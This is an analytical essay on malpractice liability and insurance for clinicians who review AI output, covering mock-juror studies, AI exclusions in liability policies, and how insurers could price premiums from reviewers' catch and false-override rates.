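Suppose an AI tool misses a small bleed in a patient's brain, the radiologist agrees that the scan is clear, and another doctor gives a drug that makes the bleeding worse. The developer had warned radiologists in the manual that the tool often misses small bleeds. If the court applies the doctrine, the patient will probably lose a claim that the developer failed to warn them. The same warning helps the patient's case against the radiologist, who had been told to look for this kind of error.

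Even if the manual contained no such warning, the patient would normally have to show that a warning would have changed what the radiologist did. This is harder to prove if the radiologist testifies that they always check for small bleeds. A more competent reviewer can therefore weaken the case against the developer, even when the developer did not disclose a known fault.

The developer can still be liable, because the doctrine concerns warnings and the patient can argue that the tool's design was defective. The developer may reply that the radiologist's carelessness caused the injury, but courts often hold an earlier party responsible if the later mistake was foreseeable. Doctors have accepted wrong advice in many experiments, so a developer would struggle to call the radiologist's mistake unforeseeable. In many states the jury can divide the blame, which would reduce the developer's share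 without removing it. How courts will treat AI is still uncertain, because few malpractice cases about it have reached them.

If a patient uses a chatbot alone, the developer has no doctor to warn and can't rely on the doctrine or the FDA's exemption. Developers therefore have two legal reasons to put a licensed person between their product and the patient, and neither depends on how many errors that person catches.

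### What mock jurors think

Because real cases are scarce, researchers have asked the public to judge invented ones. In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults, of whom 1,356 remained after comprehension checks and other exclusions. Each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. In the story, an AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high. Her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

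In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts have no lay jury in these cases and rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts.

The table shows the average ratings, arranged by the dose that the patient actually received. A higher rating means less blame.

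| Who judged | Standard dose, AI followed | Standard dose, AI rejected | Unusual dose, AI followed | Unusual dose, AI rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | about 6.1 | 5.31 |

In 2020, following the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. US participants therefore cared more about whether the doctor had followed the AI than about whether the treatment was standard. Legal scholars, however, had expected the law's preference for standard care to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice.

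Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that their US results replicate the earlier ones. The pattern is the same, but the advantage of following the AI was only 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size. Public opinion may have changed, or the difference may come from how the second study recruited people and framed the question. The German physicians were more lenient overall, and they rated a doctor who followed the AI about the same whichever dose it had recommended.

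In all four stories, the treatment harmed the patient, so doctors who followed the AI had followed bad advice, and those who rejected it had, as Tobia and colleagues interpret the stories, rejected good advice. Participants may have disliked only the rejection of advice that turned out to be right, not rejection in general. The same problem arises in real lawsuits, because a doctor who overrules a wrong AI and protects the patient gives nobody a reason to sue.

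A second group of experiments used radiologists as defendants. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Some versions of the story included no AI. In others, an AI had either missed the problem too or found it, and some participants also learned the AI's error rates.

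In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story included no AI. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it. Compared with working alone, agreeing with a wrong AI gave the radiologist little or no protection, but contradicting a correct one made participants more likely to side with the patient.

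When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its "no bleed" results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. This is slightly odd, because a radiologist who knows that a tool misses bleeds has more reason to look carefully. Perhaps participants took the error rate as a sign that bleeds are hard to see.

These results suggest that the law may push doctors towards accepting AI output. Suppose patients win 75% of cases in which a doctor wrongly overrides an AI and 50% of cases in which a doctor wrongly accepts its output, and that both mistakes do equal harm. If the chance that the AI is wrong is p, the doctor will lose a case with probability 0.75(1 − p) after overriding it and 0.5p after accepting its output. A doctor who wanted only to avoid losing would override the AI when p was above 60%, but the patient would be better off if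 the doctor overrode it whenever p was above 50%. The real effect is probably smaller, because doctors think about more than lawsuits.

This pressure can harm patients even when nobody misses anything. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that the consequences reviewers face for disagreeing with AI lead to extra scans, tests and anxiety.

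Reviewing a scan first without the AI and then with it may reduce the pressure. In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues gave 282 people the brain bleed case, with an AI that had correctly flagged the scan. Some read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Others read that the radiologist had looked once without the AI and again with it. In the first group, 106 of 142 people (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the second.

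Both radiologists missed the same bleed and harmed the patient equally, so the participants were rewarding a careful procedure. The procedure is worth encouraging here because it probably also helps reviewers catch errors. But a hospital could record a hurried first look mainly to protect itself. According to AJMC (2026), the researchers don't know whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality.

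All of these participants read short written stories. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case with each other, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. The results are better evidence about the direction of jurors' sympathies than about how often doctors would lose.

### Fair responsibility or convenient blame

Making a qualified reviewer responsible has advantages. The reviewer can examine the particular case, which the developer never sees, and the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to do so carefully. An injured patient also knows whom to sue, and a licensed doctor usually has insurance. If nobody were responsible for an approved AI decision, the patient could face a dispute in which the hospital and the software's developer blame each other.

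On the opposing view, the law may be blaming people for errors they had little chance of catching. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to a car's crumple zone. Just as the crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, the nearest human protects the technology and the organisation behind it by taking the blame.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators and the press put much of the blame on the operators, who were qualified and in charge but had failed to realise that a valve was stuck open. The light on their control panel misled them because it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve.

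Ben Green (2022) makes a similar criticism of legislation in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey of 41 policies. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies give false reassurance and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty systems. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it.

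Green's general claim is too strong for medicine. Specialists do catch some errors, and the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County often resisted faulty scores. Malpractice law also gives doctors some protection against unfair blame, because a doctor isn't negligent for missing something that a reasonable colleague would also have missed. But this protection only works if the court learns how hard the error was to catch under the doctor's working conditions. Mock jurors who knew only that an AI had found the bleed were quick to blame the radiologist.

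It seems fair to hold a reviewer responsible when they had the information, time and authority to catch the error, but a licence is not evidence that they had any of these. It is reasonable to blame a pharmacist who ignores a kidney test on the screen. If the hospital hid the test or allowed three seconds for each prescription, the hospital deserves more of the blame. Employers often pay for their staff's negligence, but a finding against an employee can still damage that person's career, and it may leave the three-second limit in place.

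Green proposes that an agency should have to show that the planned human oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and that the public should be able to examine the evidence. This could be expensive for hospitals, because measuring rare errors takes thousands of cases. Developers could pay for some of the testing and share the results with their customers, though each hospital would still have to check that its own reviewers work under conditions similar to those in the tests.

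An easier first step would be to keep records of those conditions. *Article 26* will require organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. If the logs show when a reviewer opened and approved each output, they could help a doctor prove that there was no time to check. But malpractice claims often begin more than six months after the injury, so a hospital that kept its logs only for the minimum period might have deleted them by then.

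## How insurers could price reviewer competence

When a patient wins a malpractice claim, an insurer usually pays. Insurers therefore have a financial reason to find out how many errors a reviewer lets through, and they could charge a clinic less if its reviewers let few through. They already consider competence when they set premiums for doctors and pilots, though they assess it very differently in the two professions.

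### How insurers price competence now

A US malpractice insurer normally bases a doctor's premium on specialty and location, then adjusts it for other things, including past claims. Specialty makes a big difference because doctors in some specialties are sued far more often than those in others. Fierce Healthcare's *Medical professional liability premiums rise for 7th straight year* describes an American Medical Association survey in which 53.1% of general surgeons had ever been sued, compared with 9.2% of psychiatrists.

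Malpractice insurers' specialty rates mainly reflect how dangerous the work is. Surgeons are presumably no less competent than psychiatrists, but a surgical mistake can cause an obvious and expensive injury. Only the adjustment for past claims concerns how well a particular doctor does the work, and past claims are a crude measure of that. Bobby Mukkamala, president of the American Medical Association, points out that a claim does not mean the doctor made a mistake, and that most cases end without a finding that the doctor was at fault.

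Aircraft insurers assess competence more directly. A policy for a small plane typically names the pilots who may fly it, or sets minimum requirements for anyone else. These can include a licence, particular ratings (such as permission to fly in cloud), total flying hours and hours in that model of plane. If a policy requires 25 hours in the model and the owner lends the plane to a friend who has only three, the insurer may refuse to pay for a crash.

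The aircraft approach suits AI review better in one respect, because an insurer can set minimum hours without waiting for crashes. A clinic's policy could require each reviewer to have a relevant qualification and to have reviewed a minimum number of outputs from the same AI tool. No insurer seems to have published premium rates based on the competence of the people who review AI output, and in 2026 insurers were still arguing about whether to cover AI at all.

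### AI cover in 2026

Most older liability policies don't mention AI. If a policy covers malpractice and has no AI exclusion, it should cover malpractice that involves AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and according to the National Law Review, they are now moving quickly to end it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for US insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026.

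These filings concern general liability policies, which cover accidents such as a visitor's fall in the waiting room and usually exclude professional services. A doctor who misses an error in an AI draft needs professional liability cover, which some insurers have also restricted. Hamilton Select has an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI, and Berkley has introduced an "absolute" exclusion that applies to any use of AI by anyone. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that similar wording will spread to more kinds of policy. An insurer with such an exclusion has no reason to assess reviewers' competence, because it won't pay for their mistakes.

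Other insurers have kept covering AI. In Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025), the chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, says the company had no AI exclusion in October 2025 and would still defend a physician if AI had played a role in a claim. She adds that some competitors were introducing special cover for practices that rely heavily on AI.

Lawyers' insurers are similarly relaxed, judging by interviews in The Daily Record's *AI hasn't triggered flood of legal malpractice claims, but insurers watching*. In August 2026 they were urging law firms to verify AI-generated work, but were not broadly raising premiums or excluding AI claims. Berkley Select, which belongs to the group behind the "absolute" exclusion, had no AI exclusion for lawyers and did not ask firms extra questions about their use of AI. Chris Newbold of the insurer ALPS expects his company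 to start asking such questions. He thinks how a firm controls its use of AI will matter more than whether it uses AI.

Insurers may be calm partly because fabricated citations cost them little. Malpractice policies typically don't cover fines or other court sanctions, so a lawyer who files an invented case often pays the penalty personally.

Having a human reviewer can affect whether an insurance policy pays. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* gives the example of an AI note-taking tool that invents a critical detail, after which the patient dies from a misdiagnosis. If a physician read the note and missed the error, this is ordinary malpractice, and professional liability insurance should cover it. If the note triggered a prescription with no human involved, coverage depends on the exact wording of the policy. The article also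 reports that Cowbell, a US insurer, plans to sell a policy from January 2027 that covers AI agents acting without a required approval.

Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, says it has a malpractice policy for the AI itself. The company describes the policy as a way to hold its system to the same legal standards as a doctor (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, Fortune). The press reports do not give the price, limits or exclusions, so it isn't clear whether the insurer charged less because physicians were checking every renewal.

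It is also unclear what the policy would have to pay for. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company behind such an AI is responsible as a prescribing doctor is, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Under the pilot agreement, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, patients keep the right to sue Doctronic.

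More companies may soon need this kind of cover. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model law from the Cicero Institute, a US think tank, would create a licence for companies whose AI treats patients and require them to carry insurance equivalent to a doctor's.

### A premium based on residual error

An insurer that wanted to price review could start from the number of wrong decisions that remain afterwards. The pure premium is the part of the price that covers expected claims, before expenses and profit:

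**pure premium = outputs × residual error × chance that a wrong outcome leads to a paid claim × average claim**

In the earlier worked example, 10,000 outputs led to 280 wrong decisions with a specialist, 500 with no review and 735 with a lay reviewer. Suppose that 0.2% of wrong decisions lead to a paid claim and that the average claim is $250,000. Both figures are invented. The last column assumes that expenses and profit make up 30% of the final price.

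| | Wrong outcomes | Expected paid claims | Pure premium | Final premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 280 | 0.56 | $140,000 | $200,000 |
| No review | 500 | 1.00 | $250,000 | about $357,000 |
| Lay reviewer | 735 | 1.47 | $367,500 | $525,000 |

Each wrong outcome costs the insurer $500 on average, although 499 out of 500 cost it nothing. The specialist saves $110,000 in expected claims compared with no review. If the specialist spends two minutes on each output, those savings would cover a rate of up to $330 an hour.

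The false override rate affects this premium much more than the catch rate does. If the specialist catches one percentage point fewer of the AI's errors, the pure premium rises by $2,250. If they wrongly override one percentage point more of the correct outputs, it rises by $47,500, because there are 19 times as many correct outputs as wrong ones. An insurer that asked only how many errors a reviewer catches could badly misprice the policy.

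The chance of a claim may also depend on the kind of mistake. Mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who contradicted a correct AI than on those who agreed with a wrong one. If a false override had a 0.3% chance of leading to a paid claim and an uncorrected AI error still had a 0.2% chance, the specialist's pure premium would rise to about $164,000 and the lay reviewer's to about $439,000.

Legislation could change these chances too. In November 2026 Utah's AI office posted a draft law for the state's 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), courts would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong AI output had met the standard of care, unless the system showed something that could reasonably have revealed the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer. Subtle errors might then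 cost the clinician's insurer less and the hospital's insurer more.

The closest published model predates today's AI. *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Medical Malpractice Claims* (Lee, Guthrie and Girvan, 2021), a report for the Society of Actuaries, estimated how AI would affect claims against New York radiologists over diagnostic errors. For 2026, it assumed that 85% of radiologists would use AI, that AI would affect 65% of imaging, that 65% of the claims concerned a missed or wrong diagnosis, and that AI would reduce such errors by 30%. Multiplying these figures gives a 10.8% fall in paid claims.

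That figure assumes the law stays as it is. If the law treated the AI as a separate person with its own insurance, the radiologists' claims would fall by 35.9%. If radiologists kept half the responsibility for errors involving AI, their claims would fall by 23.3%. In this model, who is liable matters more than how accurate the AI is, though much of the apparent saving would come from moving claims to another insurer.

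The model has no term for reviewer skill. Its 30% reduction in errors comes mostly from studies that compared the AI's missed diagnoses with radiologists', so it assumes that radiologists get the full benefit of the AI's accuracy. The trials of doctors and AI working together suggest that doctors often don't. An insurer could vary the error reduction by reviewer. If good reviewers reduced errors by 40% and poor ones by 10%, their claims would fall by 14.4% and 3.6% respectively.

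Lee, Guthrie and Girvan also found that actual payments on claims against New York doctors over diagnostic errors averaged about $650,000, and they assumed the same average for radiologists. Using that figure instead of the invented $250,000 would make every pure premium in the table 2.6 times as high but leave the ratios between them unchanged.

The average cost of a claim is hard to estimate because a few claims are enormous. The nine jury awards against radiologists in the data averaged $7.6 million, but two of them, for $12 million and $53.7 million, made up nearly all of the total. The other seven averaged roughly $0.4 million. A clinic's few past claims are therefore a poor guide to the cost of its next one.

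### What an insurer could measure

Credentials are the cheapest evidence of competence to check. They probably help to separate specialists from lay reviewers, and the difference between those groups in the example is large, but they are much less useful for comparing specialists with each other. Years of experience are no better for this, since they did not predict which radiologists gained from AI in Yu and colleagues' study.

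Caseload may deserve more attention than it gets. In Lijo's search model, the faster reviewer catches 59% of errors with 4.5 minutes per case and 18% with one minute. If this reviewer repairs 90% of the errors they catch and wrongly overrides 1% of correct outputs, the pure premium is about $164,000 with 4.5 minutes per case and about $257,000 with one. The same reviewer is worth a large discount in a clinic that allows 4.5 minutes per case, but is slightly worse than no review in a clinic that allows only one. Insurers could check the time per case from software logs, although a long gap between opening and approving an output may only mean that the reviewer was away from the screen.

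Override records are also available in some places. Under the Utah agreement, Doctronic must report monthly how often physicians agreed with the AI's approvals and refusals. An insurer could count dangerous disagreements more heavily than trivial ones by using risk grades like those Doctronic provided to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, though it would want someone other than the insured company to assign the grades.

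An override rate alone can be very misleading. In the worked example, the specialist overrides 445 of the 10,000 outputs (4.5%) and the lay reviewer 385 (3.9%). The rates are almost the same, but 315 of the specialist's overrides replace a wrong answer with a right one, compared with only 50 of the lay reviewer's. To tell the two reviewers apart, the insurer needs an independent check of a sample of both the outputs they overrode and those they accepted.

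Figures from before deployment can mislead in a similar way. Doctronic has said that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, based on treatment plans in a study of 500 urgent-care visits. In the Utah pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals. An underwriter who had relied on the 99.2% figure would have expected about 8 disagreements per 1,000 proposals instead of about 90.

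Seeded-error tests measure the catch rate directly. The insurer, or a testing company it trusts, could run them, provided the software stops any seeded errors the reviewer misses before they reach a patient. Chance limits the result's precision. If a reviewer catches 70 of 100 seeded errors, the standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 100, or about 4.6 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, roughly 9 points either way.

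| Seeded errors | 95% margin around a catch rate of 70% |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±18 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 400 | ±4.5 points |
| 900 | ±3 points |

With 100 seeded errors, the specialist's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%, which corresponds to a pure premium from about $160,000 down to $120,000. That range is narrow enough to distinguish the specialist from a lay reviewer who catches 20%, but too wide to rank two good specialists, because the margin of error on the difference between their catch rates is about 13 points.

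False overrides, where a reviewer wrongly changes a correct output, take more work to measure. If a reviewer does this to 1% of correct outputs, the insurer would need about 1,500 correct outputs to measure the rate to within half a percentage point, and someone would have to verify that those outputs are correct. Given how much false overrides cost in the example, this could be worth paying for.

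### How much weight to give a record

An insurer shouldn't take a test result or claims record entirely at face value, because luck affects both. Actuaries deal with this through credibility weighting, which blends an insured's own record with the average for similar insureds:

**estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × class average**

Z is a number between 0 and 1. In a common version of the method, Z = n / (n + K), where n is the amount of data and K is the random variation in a single observation divided by the variation between the insureds' true averages. Z is therefore higher when there is more data, when results vary less by chance, or when the insureds' true averages differ more.

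Suppose specialists catch 60% of seeded errors on average, and their true catch rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. K is then 23. A test with 100 seeded errors gets a weight of 100/123, or 81%, so a reviewer who catches 70 of them has an estimated catch rate of about 68%.

Claims are much weaker evidence because they are rare. The clinic with the specialist has an expected 0.56 paid claims a year. If the true claim rates of similar clinics have a standard deviation of 30% of the average, K is about 20 years, and five years of claims would get a weight of only 20%. The insurer can learn more from a few weeks of seeded-error testing, at least about the catch rate.

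The same problem affects individual doctors. In the American Medical Association's survey, 1.8% of physicians had faced a lawsuit in the previous year. At that rate, a doctor has an 83% chance of getting through ten years without one. A doctor who is twice as likely to face a lawsuit still has a 69% chance, so a clean record is only weak evidence of lower risk.

Claims also take an average of about five years to settle after the event, according to Lee, Guthrie and Girvan. Most payments insurers make in 2026 therefore concern decisions from around 2021, before hospitals used language models to draft anything. Even if a clinic had enough claims to be statistically useful, they would involve reviewers who were checking a different system or none at all.

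### Turning ratings into policy terms

The most obvious use of a rating is to set a discount. With a class average catch rate of 60% and the specialist's other rates unchanged, the pure premium is $162,500. With the blended estimate of 68%, the premium falls to about $144,000, which justifies a discount of about 11%. Using the raw 70% would give a discount of about 14%. The insurer would have to subtract the cost of running the test, so the scheme makes more sense for a hospital group than for a small practice.

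An insurer could also name the approved reviewers in the policy, as aircraft insurers name pilots. Anyone else would have to meet minimum requirements, such as a specialist qualification and a recent test on the same AI model. This would prevent a hospital from earning a discount with its best radiologist and then giving the work to whoever is free. Refusing to pay could be harsh if a reviewer falls ill and a less qualified colleague steps in for a day. A higher deductible for outputs that an unapproved person reviewed would be gentler.

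Caseload limits would be easier to enforce, because the hospital's software could stop releasing outputs once a reviewer reached the limit. The law might also help insurers. The blog Nonalgorithmic reports that under Utah's draft, review by a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or poorly informed about the case would not count as meaningful. As the blog describes it, the draft does not give a number of minutes, so insurers could end up setting one.

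According to Bloomberg Law, some AI insurance policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A reviewer's rating should probably also be tied to the model version, since a catch rate measured on one version's errors may not apply to the next version. The policy could require reviewers to retake the test after each major update.

Audits would check whether the clinic keeps its promises during the year. Mondaq's *Why Continuous Monitoring Will Define AI Insurance* suggests that monitoring, including data on human overrides, could partly substitute for the missing claims history. It compares monitoring with the multi-factor logins that cyber insurers already expect. Its forecast, which comes from a law firm and does not describe current practice, is that companies without monitoring may have to bear more of each loss, accept lower limits or go without cover.

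### What could go wrong

Any rating gives people a reason to look good on whatever it measures. Reviewers who know they are taking a test may slow down, reread everything and catch errors they would normally miss. Hiding seeded errors in ordinary work helps, but only if they are about as rare as real ones, since people who keep finding mistakes will start looking harder. If a clinic adds one seeded error to every hundred outputs, a reviewer who handles 10,000 outputs a year needs the whole year to complete a test of 100.

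Some measures could also be unfair. *AI in Medical Professional Liability*, an article by Waszak and Lipham for the malpractice insurers' trade association, describes how insurers could use AI to build detailed risk profiles of physicians from health records, surgical outcomes and past claims. Waszak and Lipham warn that hidden biases in the data could lead to discriminatory prices, and that insurers might be unable to explain the results. A specialist who takes the hardest cases will leave more errors than a colleague who takes easy ones. Unless insurers adjust for case difficulty, hospitals will have a reason to keep difficult cases away from their best reviewers.

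Moral hazard is the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else pays for the damage. Suppose a clinic cuts its reviewer's time from 4.5 minutes to one minute per case, which saves about 583 hours of work a year but raises expected claims by about $93,000. If the reviewer costs $100 an hour, the clinic saves about $58,000. An uninsured clinic would lose more than that in claims, but a clinic with a fixed premium would keep the savings and leave the insurer with the extra claims. A deductible or a caseload limit would reduce this temptation.

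But if the reviewer costs more than about $160 an hour, as many specialists do, cutting review time saves more money than it adds in claims, even if the clinic pays every claim itself. It also creates about 185 more wrong decisions, most of which never lead to a payment. This seems to me the most serious limit on insurance as a safeguard, because a correctly priced premium is based on claims, and most harm to patients doesn't result in one.

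Specialists may also attract larger claims, because courts hold them to a higher standard than generalists and hospitals tend to send them the cases where a mistake does the most damage. In the example, the specialist's premium would equal the premium for no review if each of their wrong outcomes cost the insurer about 1.8 times as much. An insurer that simply compared claims could then wrongly conclude that specialist review has no benefit. The insurer should compare reviewers who do the same work. It should also account for the fact that when no doctor is involved, the patient may sue the developer instead, which moves the cost to a different policy.

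A fault in a widely used AI model could be much worse for an insurer than one careless reviewer. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics like the one with the specialist, all using the same model. It expects to pay 560 claims a year, and if the claims are independent, the total will usually be within about 46 of that. If a bad update doubles the AI's error rate from 5% to 10%, wrong decisions at each clinic rise from 280 to 460, and the insurer can expect to pay 920 claims.

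Competent reviewers limit the damage, since the same update would add 180 wrong decisions at a clinic with a specialist reviewer and 435 at one with a lay reviewer. But this holds only if specialists catch the new errors as often as the old ones. If the update produces a subtle error that most specialists miss, it will get through at all 1,000 clinics, however good their ratings are. The insurer could limit how many of its customers use the same model, or buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) against a shared fault.

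*Digital health AI adoption is outpacing the policies covering it* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report by the insurer Beazley, which warns that one injury involving AI can lead to claims under malpractice, cyber, technology and general liability policies at once. Beazley sells this kind of cover, so it benefits if readers worry. Its claims over the past decade are more informative. Improper supervision was the second most important cause of loss in healthcare, after medical negligence, though the article doesn't separate supervision of AI from supervision of people.

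### Whether to wait for outcome data

In *The precipice of real AI-driven change in health care*, Jared Kaplan (2026) of the malpractice insurer Indigo argues that prices should follow evidence about outcomes. Kaplan compares malpractice insurance with home insurance, where insurers gave discounts for smart smoke alarms and leak sensors after these had measurably reduced losses, and with car insurance, where Lemonade gives a discount to Tesla drivers who use the car's self-driving mode. Kaplan expects malpractice insurers to offer similar discounts, but only once AI tools have produced similar evidence at scale.

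Kaplan has a commercial interest in how this market develops. The website that carries Indigo's *AI Liability & Medical Malpractice* offers malpractice cover for 17 specialties. An insurer that waits can also keep charging its existing rates. Still, the argument for waiting is reasonable. Nobody has shown that reviewers who do well on seeded-error tests have fewer claims, and an insurer that gives discounts for the wrong thing will lose money.

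The comparison with cars and houses has a weakness, though. Car crashes are common and insurers settle most of them quickly, so they soon learn whether a new feature works. With a five-year delay, malpractice insurers would learn in 2031 how well reviewers handled the AI of 2026, and by then the result might have little bearing on the AI in use.

The data insurers would need may not exist unless someone starts collecting it now. Fakti.bg's *Insurers argue over who will bear the risk of artificial intelligence* reports that Daniel Roth of the insurer Axa XL told a conference that insurers may never know for sure whether AI played a part in a data breach. Malpractice insurers could face the same problem if a hospital kept no record of which model wrote a draft or how long the reviewer spent on it. Utah's draft law would require hospitals to record which version of each tool they run and when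 a clinician must review its output.

Insurers could begin with a small discount for any clinic that runs seeded-error tests and shares the results, whatever the scores. Insurers would risk little money, and clinics would have less reason to cheat. Measures available sooner than claims, such as patient complaints and corrected diagnoses, could indicate early on whether the scores predict anything. Once the claims arrived, insurers could compare them with the scores and set the discounts accordingly.
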